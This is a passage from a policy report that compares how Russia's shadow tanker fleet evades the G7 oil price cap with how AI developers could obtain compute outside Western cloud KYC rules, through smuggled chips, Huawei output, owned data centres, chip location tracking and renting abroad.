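cost of one more barrel of capacity = the discounted sum, over all later quarters, of (world price − 15 dollars − cap)

With a cap of 60 dollars, the world price in the model is about 97 dollars, so each barrel that Russia moves to its own fleet earns about 22 dollars more. Once Russia has no oil left to sell at the cap, the cost of producing the last barrel replaces the cap in the formula. The fleet then grows until another barrel would earn no more than it costs to produce.

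Cardoso and colleagues started the fleet at 2 million barrels a day and chose the cost of expansion so that it reached 5.2 million after two years. By about that time, sales at the cap end. The model also produces some surprising results:

- A lower cap makes Russia build its fleet faster. Over 20 years, the cap that hurts Russia most is 69.35 dollars, not 60 or 45.
- A full ban on services hurts Russia more than the 60-dollar cap for only one quarter. Over the whole period, it leaves Russia with profits about 2% higher than the cap does.
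- Stricter enforcement also speeds up the building. If officials audit every suspicious cargo and not just one in five, Russia's total profit rises from 381 to 384 billion dollars.

These results depend on the world price rising when the cap falls. Russia then sells less oil at the cap, which pushes up the world price, so it earns more on every barrel it ships on its own tankers. If Russia already has a sizeable fleet, that gain can exceed its loss on capped sales. The effect disappears if Russia acts as a monopolist and accounts for its own influence on the price, because it would already have held back the oil.

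### Testing the model

The assumption that Russia's own tankers can carry only a limited amount fits the record well. In June 2026 damaged refineries left Russia with more crude to export, and its shadow fleet was too small for the extra volume, according to S&P Global's *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat* (2026). Greek tankers carried about 25 million barrels that month, up from 20.6 million in April.

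Sellers also respond to the gap between the market price and the cap, though not as regularly as in the model. Tankers linked to the G7 and its allies carried 27.1% of Russian crude in December 2025. Their share fell to 20.3% in March 2026, when the price of Urals rose above the cap (Lin 2026, *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap*). It recovered to 33.2% in May, even though oil was expensive. Lin attributes the recovery to the American exemption for Russian oil, which made shipowners bolder. In July, when Urals briefly fell below the cap, the share reached 36.2%.

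Russia was predicted to stop using Western services after two years, but it has not. In the version of the model with weak enforcement, Russia keeps using Western-insured ships for oil sold above the cap until about 2029. The prices of October 2026 fit this version better, which means that false attestations have slowed the growth of the shadow fleet, because traders who can get away with lying to a British insurer have less need to buy tankers.

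Other parts of the model don't match what happened. Its figure of 5.2 million barrels a day is based on how much oil Russia sent to non-Western countries, but Greek ships carried much of that oil. The KSE Institute estimates that the shadow fleet exported only 3.6 million barrels a day in October 2026, nearly four years after the cap began. The model also has Russian exports falling by about a third, from 7.4 to 5 million barrels a day, as soon as the 60-dollar cap begins. Exports actually hardly fell, partly because Urals crude was selling below the cap at first.

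That last error affects the comparison between the cap and a ban. In a later appendix, Cardoso and colleagues let the cost of extra production rise more steeply near full output, so that a lower price reduces exports less. With a moderately steep cost curve, which best fits the change in Russian supply between 2021 and 2023, the cap still hurts Russia slightly more than a ban, but a somewhat steeper curve reverses the ranking. The ranking also reverses if a 10% rise in the oil price leads other countries to raise output by more than about 1%, which is within the range of published estimates.

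The model is therefore weak evidence that a ban or a lower cap would help Russia. Its more robust result is that the difference is small in every version. Once a seller can build its own fleet, the level of the cap matters much less than how fast the seller can add ships.

### Replacement insurance and oil spills

Russian insurers now supply many of the certificates that shadow tankers show to ports. The KSE Institute found at least 30 shadow tankers covered by three Russian companies, AlfaStrakhovanie, Sogaz and Balance Insurance, in April 2026, and at least 44 in May. In October it counted 78 with Russian insurance of any kind, or 42% of the shadow tankers in use. Some of that increase may come from counting more insurers.

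An insurance certificate that a port accepts may still be worth little after an accident. Insurers in the International Group share large claims among themselves and buy reinsurance on the world market, which Russian companies under sanctions mostly cannot do. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, refers to more than 700 tankers without reliable insurance.

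The ships are also old. Ukrinform's *About 17% of world's tankers belong to Russia's shadow fleet*, a summary of a New York Times article, puts their average age at more than 20 years, compared with 13 for other tankers. In October 2026, about 65 of the 68 shadow tankers loading in the Baltic were over 15 years old. Old tankers need more maintenance, and an owner who expects to use one for only a few more years has little reason to pay for it.

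A spill could do a lot of damage. The Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker that broke up off Spain in 2002, spilled about 63,000 tonnes of fuel oil and polluted the coast from Portugal to France. A 700,000-barrel cargo of Urals is larger, at about 95,000 tonnes. If the insurer did not pay, an international fund financed by oil importers would cover part of the cost, and the country with the polluted coast would probably bear much of the rest. The shadow fleet is therefore cheaper to run than it would be if the people who profit from it paid its full cost.

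Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade* recommends persuading flag states to require adequate insurance. Chatham House goes further and proposes a worldwide ban on badly insured tankers, based on ratings of insurance companies. Either rule would make the shadow fleet more expensive to run, and no one would need to know the price of its oil to enforce it.

### Listing ships, owners and insurers

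A government can also put a tanker on a sanctions list. An EU listing closes European ports to the ship and bars European companies from serving it, but does not stop it from sailing between Russia and China.

The best evidence for listing comes from February 2024, when the US sanctioned 14 tankers belonging to Sovcomflot. Cardoso and colleagues cite an analysis by the economists Robin Brooks and Ben Harris, who found that the ships stopped carrying Russian oil and the world price did not jump. Brooks and Harris suspected that tankers using Western services had taken over the cargoes. In the model, listing works when this happens, because Russia exports the same amount but gets less for some of it.

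Even then, the simulated effect is modest. If Russia loses 31% of its fleet in the third year and enforcement is weak, its total profit falls by 1.9%. If enforcement is perfect, so that Russia was using no Western ships beforehand, the loss of tankers pushes up the world price and Russia's profit rises by 1.2%. Profit falls much further, by 40%, only if Russia loses the entire fleet and is prevented from rebuilding it.

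Later listings covered many more ships and had mixed results. Dodonov and colleagues found that 140 of the 621 tankers on Western lists loaded Russian oil in December 2025. Because a tanker on a two-month round trip loads only every other month, perhaps 280 were still in the trade. The others may have been idle, storing oil or carrying it for Iran, and some might have left the Russian trade even without being listed.

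The listed ships that remained still carried most of the shadow fleet's oil. In June 2026, tankers on the EU's list carried 48% of Russia's seaborne oil exports and 89% of what the shadow fleet carried, according to the KSE Institute. Between October and November 2025, the share of crude on sanctioned shadow tankers rose by 21 percentage points, while the share on other shadow tankers fell by 11. Much of the change probably came from ships that were newly sanctioned and kept sailing.

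Listing does make a ship less valuable. A European broker told S&P Global in late 2025 that unlisted tankers could charge 30% more for freight. If a voyage normally costs 10 dollars a barrel, the difference is about 2 million dollars a cargo. That is a real loss to the owner, but much less than the 33 million dollars that avoiding the cap was worth in October 2026.

With most of the active fleet already listed, the EU has started to target the businesses that keep the tankers running. In July 2026 it added 41 ships, bringing its total to 673, and listed a crewing agency for the first time (Schuler, 2026, *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto*). It also made it possible to list ships that refuel the fleet or help it transfer oil at sea.

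On 16 November the EU listed 113 people and organisations, many of them outside shipping. *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (Schuler, 2026) describes two Russians who managed companies that owned sanctioned tankers, several of which once belonged to Sovcomflot. The EU also listed Lidoil, a Dubai company that it accused of managing tankers through shell companies, and a Moscow firm that had raised money for Lidoil's network.

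Balance Insurance was on the same list because it had covered a sanctioned tanker, the Garuda. The listing may make its certificates harder to use in ports that comply with EU sanctions. It could also make it harder for European spill victims to collect from the company. A shipowner who loses this insurer may choose a worse one.

It is too early to measure the effect of the November listings. An owner can replace a shell company in days, but replacing a manager with trained staff or an insurer that ports recognise takes longer. Listing such managers and insurers should therefore have a longer-lasting effect, if banks and ports outside the coalition pay attention to the listings.

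### Failure or part of the design

*Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed* counts the growth of the shadow fleet against the policy. FREE Policy Briefs is milder, arguing that the cap worked at first and then lost much of its effect because of the fleet and fraudulent paperwork. Russia's crude exports were still 6% above their pre-invasion volume in the fourth year of the war, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). The high price Russia received for its exports in October 2026 is a sign that the cap failed, but the high volume is not, because keeping Russian oil on the market was one of the cap's two aims.

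American officials have defended the cap by arguing, correctly, that money Russia spends on tankers cannot be spent on weapons. As a rough estimate, 400 tankers at 35 million dollars each would cost 14 billion dollars, about 20 days of Russia's oil export revenue in October 2026. An extra 5 dollars a barrel on 3.6 million barrels a day would add 6.6 billion dollars a year, or 3 to 5% of annual revenue at the monthly rates of January and October. The ships cost Russia less than the full 14 billion dollars, because independent owners bought some of them with their own money and all of them keep some resale or scrap value.

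Cardoso and colleagues calculate a much larger loss, about a quarter of Russia's oil profits over 20 years. But they compare the cap with a world without any sanctions, so their figure includes the cost of losing European customers, which Russia would have borne under the embargo alone.

The defence also looks partly like hindsight. In 2022 the coalition expected Russia to keep using Western ships and accept the capped price, and a seller that buys its own tankers does neither. The need to assemble a fleet did give the coalition some time. But most of the spending on ships came in the first two years, and a tanker bought for 35 million dollars in 2023 could earn back nearly all of that on a single voyage in October 2026.

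## AI computing beyond the reach of Western cloud providers

Russia escaped the price cap mostly by using old tankers that needed no Western services. A developer that Western cloud providers refuse to serve could buy smuggled or Chinese-made chips, or run its own data centre with chips it bought lawfully. Adding up the capacities of these three sources could count some chips twice, because a smuggled chip may end up in a developer's own data centre.

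### Smuggled chips

In the largest smuggling case so far, American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to ship servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that all three were connected to Super Micro Computer, a big American server maker that one of them co-founded. The charges are unproven, and prosecutors did not name the company as a defendant.

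Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made the estimate from both ends of the trade:

- Public allegations of diverted or missing chips added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion had come to light. The result was 530,000.
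- Journalists had counted dozens of sellers in China and described the size of their orders. Multiplying sellers by sales, and adding something for chips that bypass the open market, gave 700,000.

The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smuggling may be easier or harder to hide than these. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of the alleged total, and no court has ruled on either case.

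Customs records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, together worth $13.4 million.

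Chip smuggling into China seems to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's central estimate is 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. For 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Part of the growth in 2025 came from a temporary American ban on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell in China. Recent prosecutions may slow the trade, but a new ban on legal sales would make it more profitable.

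### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. They are slower than Nvidia's and amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia will produce. At the extremes of the estimate, that percentage reaches 6%.

Epoch AI derived these numbers from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Before the United States restricted this memory in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half will use a slower kind.

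Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than it makes now. Its output could then grow to 12 to 18 million in 2030 if Chinese memory factories expand as quickly as in the most optimistic forecasts.

Other estimates for 2026 are much lower. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites one from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. That is very roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100s.

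Rules on training usually set a fixed compute threshold, so Huawei's total output matters more here than its share of the world's chips, which would matter in a race for the largest model. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 33,000 H100s for 90 days, so on paper Huawei's output for 2026 would fill more than 25 clusters of that size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes an existing data centre in Inner Mongolia that has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips and cost 6.4 billion dollars to build. At the same utilisation, it could complete the run in about 36 days.

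Training a model on Huawei's chips would probably take longer than on Nvidia's, because the software for them is far less mature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan's account is accurate, Chinese developers can already do large training runs without American chips, although less efficiently.

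### Data centres that developers own

A rule on cloud rental would miss more computing power in lawfully owned data centres than in either smuggled or Chinese-made chips. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which mostly use their own or their parent companies' chips, had about 3.2 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, though that figure is uncertain by at least a million.

The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which would give Colossus 2 roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

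Since all three developers are American, Congress could close this gap by extending the rule to anyone who operates a large cluster. The rule would then cover a cluster whether its owner used it or rented it out. A rule on rentals alone would cover SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 while Anthropic rents it, but not if SpaceXAI took it back for its own use.

Congress cannot do the same for data centres in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the computing power available to Chinese companies at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A KYC rule could cover the chips in this total that they rent abroad, but not those that are domestic, smuggled or lawfully imported. The lawful imports include almost $18 billion worth of H20s bought before the April 2025 ban.

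A developer might also try to combine many sites, each too small to attract attention. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Later runs across scattered sites have been larger, but no publicly known one has reached the frontier. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, but those were huge sites connected by its own network.

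### Buying a cluster and buying a tanker

The table compares the cost of an old tanker with that of two clusters of H100s, assuming 30,000 dollars a chip and excluding buildings and power. The smaller cluster is about the size at which BIS's November 2026 rule starts to require a licence.

| | 15-year-old tanker | 760 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $35 million in 2023 | $23 million | $3 billion |
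| Time to obtain | Weeks or months second-hand, years if new | Weeks or months | Many months or years, with buildings and power |
| Useful life | Perhaps 5 to 10 more years | About 5 years for modest models | Perhaps 2 years at the frontier |
| Suppliers | Shipyards in several countries and many existing owners | Nvidia, its resellers and smugglers | Nvidia and a few rivals, most of them dependent on TSMC |
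| Visibility | Ship-tracking data and satellite images | About 1 megawatt, in an ordinary building | About 140 megawatts, visible from space |

A small developer can leave the regulated market cheaply. Renting 760 H100s at 2 dollars an hour costs 13 million dollars a year, so buying them pays for itself in under two years, not counting power and staff. Smuggled chips cost more, perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, but even at the top of that range the total is 46 million dollars, not much more than the price of the tanker.

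The larger cluster costs about as much as 85 old tankers, and a frontier developer would soon have to replace it. A 15-year-old tanker holds as much oil as a new one of the same size, so the shadow fleet can rely on ships that other owners no longer want. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have matched the world's largest in September 2024, but by November 2026 it would have had less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

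Large clusters are also hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading ones already used as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images, using a model that estimates power use from cooling equipment. But a Western regulator that spots a data centre in Inner Mongolia has no power to close it, just as seeing the shadow tankers leave Primorsk does not stop them.

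### Tracking chips

Verifying where chips are would make it harder for smugglers to move thousands of them unnoticed. The most practical method is to time a signal. A server at a known location sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur therefore rules out China. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

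Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen assessed this method in *Tracking AI Chips*, a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They concluded that regulators could use it at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that it would produce leads for investigators. They also found significant shortcomings and recommended physical inspections to follow up the leads. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to find the building. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, in which case the regulator learns only that it has gone missing.

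Location checks were not yet law in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose location signals or accept periodic inspections. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option. Relying on attestations would repeat the main weakness of the oil price cap.

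On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law if it stays in the final text.

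Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software uses signal delays and server readings to judge whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small number compared with the 5.9 million chips Nvidia will make this year. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement.

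In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff privately answered, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment about this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that prototypes already run on H100s. It also objects that the industry wants proof at global scale before allowing the deployment that would provide it.

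A more serious objection is that a location feature could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues. Software that only answers a signal adds less risk than a mechanism that can disable the chip remotely, but buyers have to trust that the software does nothing else. Chinese buyers may not, given that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20. Beijing also opposes the three bills and has called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

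Rehman argues that the bill is too weak. An operator that knows when inspectors will come can bring in borrowed chips or move suspicious ones, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is, not whether its user is in Shanghai or what that user is training.

### Whether export controls speed up Chinese production

In the model of Russian tankers, stricter enforcement of the price cap made Russia build its fleet faster. Critics of American export controls expect the controls to speed up Chinese chipmaking in a similar way, because developers that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei.

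Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost 14-fold, from 340 million dollars in the third quarter of 2023 to 4.73 billion at the end of 2025. More customers also help Huawei improve its software by finding faults for its engineers to fix. Chinese chips are even beginning to be used for training runs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that shortages have forced Chinese companies to adapt, but that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

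The growth in revenue is weaker evidence than it looks, because demand for AI chips rose everywhere in those years and Huawei would have sold more even without controls. Much of what it sold also relied heavily on parts made outside mainland China. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or obtained illegally.

Beijing also promotes Chinese chips even when American ones are available. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that in 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of two Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, apparently to help domestic manufacturers. Chinese developers seem to prefer Nvidia, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep training on Western chips for several years whenever they can get them. This suggests that export controls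 do push some customers towards Huawei, but that lifting them would not stop China from building its own chip industry.

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. His case is strongest for the next few years. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips raises demand for Huawei's, but restrictions on memory and manufacturing equipment limit how many Huawei can make. While memory is scarce, the extra demand mostly raises Huawei's prices rather than its output. The higher prices could pay for new factories, however, so critics of the controls may turn out to be right about the 2030s.

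China cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines, and Epoch AI doubts that it will produce its own before 2030. Russia never faced a comparable limit, since it could buy tankers from willing owners worldwide. The MATCH Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence bill, would press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their restrictions on chip-making equipment. A government worried about substitution therefore has more reason to maintain the equipment restrictions than to allow or forbid any particular Nvidia chip.

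### Which developers a KYC rule can reach

A KYC rule on cloud rental alone would be hard for developers like OpenAI and Anthropic to escape, because they rent nearly all their computing power and would need years to replace it. If the rule also covered owners of large clusters, it would reach Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. These companies could not avoid it by buying chips on a grey market, because no smuggler can supply a million chips a year to one American customer.

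Cloud providers can enforce rules on small developers only as long as those developers find renting convenient, so a burdensome rule would drive away many of the customers it was meant to control. A requirement to file a short report probably wouldn't drive many away, since few companies would spend millions to avoid an hour of paperwork.

Large Chinese developers are already partly out of reach. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule can deny them rented chips, which makes training slower and more expensive. If the software works, the rule cannot stop a training run of 10^26 FLOP at Horinger, but it can help keep these developers behind the frontier, perhaps until about 2030, because the largest runs will need far more chips than China is likely to have.

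Better algorithms also make any compute threshold less effective over time. At the rates of progress described earlier, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today will need only 10^25 in 15 to 40 months. The cluster of 760 H100s could then train it in about a year. A KYC rule therefore cannot contain a given ability permanently, but it can delay its spread by a few years, which may be long enough to prepare defences.

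Even this delay requires controls on chip sales. If anyone could buy 100,000 H100s without being checked, a developer refused by every cloud provider could build its own data centre, given enough money. Nvidia has started to combine checks on chip sales with checks on cloud customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before allocating chips to them. A neocloud that lies about its customers risks losing its next delivery, which matters more to a growing company than most fines. The threat works only while Nvidia's chips are scarce and clearly better than the alternatives.

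## Moving to countries with weaker rules

A shipowner or AI developer who needs a regulated service may be able to get it in a country that does not enforce the rule. Jurisdiction shopping means placing an activity or a company in a country because its rules or enforcement are weaker. An owner can move an asset, for example by registering a tanker in Sierra Leone. A company can move itself, as some oil traders did when they transferred their Russian business to Dubai. Both moves are often legal. Some owners instead commit fraud by claiming a jurisdiction falsely, for example by sailing under the flag of a country that never registered the ship.

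### How tankers change flags

A tanker can change its country of registration without going there. The owner sends documents and a fee to the new registry, receives a certificate and starts broadcasting the new nationality. Registration gives the ship legal protection, because a foreign warship generally needs that country's consent to inspect it on the high seas.

Many ship registries are open to foreign owners. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) attributes their appeal to low costs, light regulation and hidden ownership. Some governments hardly control their registries. According to Windward's *Russia Is the Leading Flag for Shadow Fleet Tankers*, many smaller countries had hired private companies to run theirs and did not know the companies were signing up shadow tankers.

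As the EU, Britain and the US put more tankers on their sanctions lists, they pressed flag states to strike those ships from their registries. Barbados and Palau expelled every sanctioned shadow vessel, and Panama cut the number under its flag by almost two-thirds after May 2025. Many ships moved to the Comoros and Gambia, where registrations peaked in June and October 2025 and then collapsed within months. By then, the EU and Britain had sanctioned the company that ran the Comoros registry.

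With fewer real flags available, more owners used false ones. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) describes fake registries with their own websites and forged documents. Some are for countries that have no international registry. At the end of 2025, 45 tankers were claiming the flag of the Netherlands Antilles, a territory dissolved in 2010, according to Windward figures in Naftemporiki's *false flags and fraudulent registries on the rise*.

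Published counts of false flags differ mainly because they cover different ships.

| Ships counted | End of 2025 | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's shadow fleet, by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air | 101 (October peak) | 45 (June 2026) |
| Tankers worldwide, by Windward | About 285 | 275 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Ships of all kinds, by the International Maritime Organization | 470 | 587 (November 2026) |

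The number of false flags worldwide kept rising, but they were becoming rarer in the Russian oil trade, mainly because European navies had started boarding the ships.

### Cameroon and the boardings of 2026

Cameroon was the second most common flag among sanctioned tankers, after Russia, when Windward counted 157 of them. A government investigation found that two websites were fraudulently handing out the country's flag, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe Targets Shadow Fleet Tankers Falsely Using Cameroon Flag, Sources Say* (2026). On 26 May 2026 Cameroon expelled 38 shadow tankers, which had changed flags 117 times in three years, or about three times each. Afterwards Windward found that 24 of them were still falsely using Cameroon's flag, while most of the others had switched to the flags of Sierra Leone, Equatorial Guinea or Russia.

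The 24 tankers were now stateless, which made them much easier to stop. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. Stateless ships also lack the right of innocent passage that foreign ships normally have through a country's territorial waters.

British commandos and crime agency officers boarded the tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel on 14 June. Ayeni's *UK Forces Board Sanctioned Tanker in Russian Shadow-Fleet Raid* (2026) reports that the ship was in British territorial waters and that this was the first such operation led by Britain. Cameroon said it had removed the tanker from its ship register almost three weeks earlier, according to BlackSeaNews' *Камерун вимагає прибрати згадки про його прапор у справі затриманого танкера*. Britain charged the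 captain with delivering banned Russian oil to a third country (MarineLink's *UK Charges Captain of Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026)), and a court ordered a trial. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026) reports that in September the authorities were still trying to prove that the flag was false.

The French navy intercepted the tanker Deliver near Sicily on 23 June and seized it two days later. It had left Primorsk for Singapore under a Cameroonian flag, weeks after Cameroon had removed the ship from its registry. According to a military source in *France Seizes ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker, Stepping Up Pressure on Russia* (Irish, 2026), the missing registration allowed the boarding, but the article quotes no legal ruling on it. The police released the captain after two days, and France let the ship go in July, once its owner had paid a fine for failing to prove the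 ship's nationality (BlackSeaNews' *Власти Франции отпустили танкер Deliver после штрафа за отсутствие действительного флага*).

Such fines are small compared with the gain from avoiding the price cap, which was about $33 million on a cargo of Russian crude in October 2026. FleetLeaks' *French Authorities Release Russian-Linked Tanker After $1 Million Fine* (2026) describes the DF Peak, which claimed Benin's flag and spent nearly six weeks in French custody. The delay would cost the owner more than the fine, because a tanker might make eight voyages a year and could almost complete one in six weeks.

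European countries had seized more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers that year by December, according to MarineLink's *Western Allies Consider More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026). That is a small part of the fleet, and European navies are short of ships and sailors, but the risk of seizure still led owners to look for a flag that would protect them.

### The Russian flag

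Russia began registering large numbers of shadow tankers under its own flag in late 2025. Monthly registrations then fell from 25 in December to three in June 2026. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, written before the British boarding, judged that Russia was unlikely to register most of the fleet, because doing so would make it openly responsible for old tankers and any oil they spilled.

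The June boardings seem to have changed that calculation. Another 86 ships joined the Russian registry between the start of July and early October, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence data in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). In October Russian-flagged ships carried 44% of the shadow fleet's exports, followed by ships flagged in Sierra Leone with 19% and Equatorial Guinea with 11%, according to the KSE Institute.

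A Russian flag makes a tanker much harder to stop, because Russia's navy escorts some Russian-flagged tankers and boarding one could start a military confrontation. The United States did board the Bella 1 after it switched to the Russian flag during a chase, arguing that a new registration could not take effect during a pursuit. That argument does not apply to a tanker that changed flags before leaving port. About 40 countries met in Paris on 4 December 2026, and many promised more boardings, but EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* notes that their statement created no new legal powers.

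The Russian flag has not made the ships safer either. In March 2026 the Arctic Metagaz, a Russian-flagged gas carrier, exploded in the Mediterranean and drifted for more than a month. Russia launched no salvage operation and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship.

Pressure could still achieve more with other flag states. Many ships use Equatorial Guinea's flag only temporarily. Of the 41 tankers that carried Russian oil under it after December 2025, 12 had changed flags again by October. A company in Cyprus operates Sierra Leone's registry, so the EU should be able to regulate that company without persuading Sierra Leone. RUSI also suggests an official list of high-risk registries, which banks and insurers could use to turn ships away.

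### Traders and ship managers

Moving a company can be even easier than changing a ship's flag. In 2022 Paramount Energy & Commodities, an oil trader in Geneva, passed its Russian business to a company in Dubai with almost the same name. Switzerland later applied the price cap, but the United Arab Emirates did not. Britain sanctioned the Dubai company in November 2023.

Sanctions usually bind a company registered in the country that imposed them, but not its foreign subsidiaries. The EU narrowed this gap in June 2024 by requiring European parent companies to use their best efforts to stop foreign subsidiaries from undermining its sanctions. The rule doesn't cover traders whose owners no longer have a European company.

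Ship management moved similarly. Sun Ship, a Dubai company, took over many of Sovcomflot's tankers in 2022. After the EU sanctioned Sun Ship in February 2023, other managers took over the ships. By October 2026, Chinese managers handled 39% of the shadow fleet's exports and Russian managers 26%, according to the KSE Institute.

Some of the traders in Hong Kong and Dubai, such as Bellatrix, were little known before the war and had not moved there from Europe. Russian sellers gave them the business that established traders had dropped. A new company is also hard to tell from an old one under another name. The 38 sanctioned tankers that Windward found under Equatorial Guinea's flag had 182 registered owners over three years, nearly five per ship.

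### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese AI developers could more simply use another country's rules by keeping the company in China and connecting over the internet to chips in Malaysia. The table compares three cases, reported by the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times in 2025, with the limit of 12 million aggregate TPP in BIS's November 2026 rule. The comparison assumes eight H100s per server in the first case and a TPP of about 36,000 for each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

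| Customer | Location | Hardware | Size compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | About 300 Nvidia servers | 3 times |
| INF Tech, Shanghai | Jakarta, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | 7 times |
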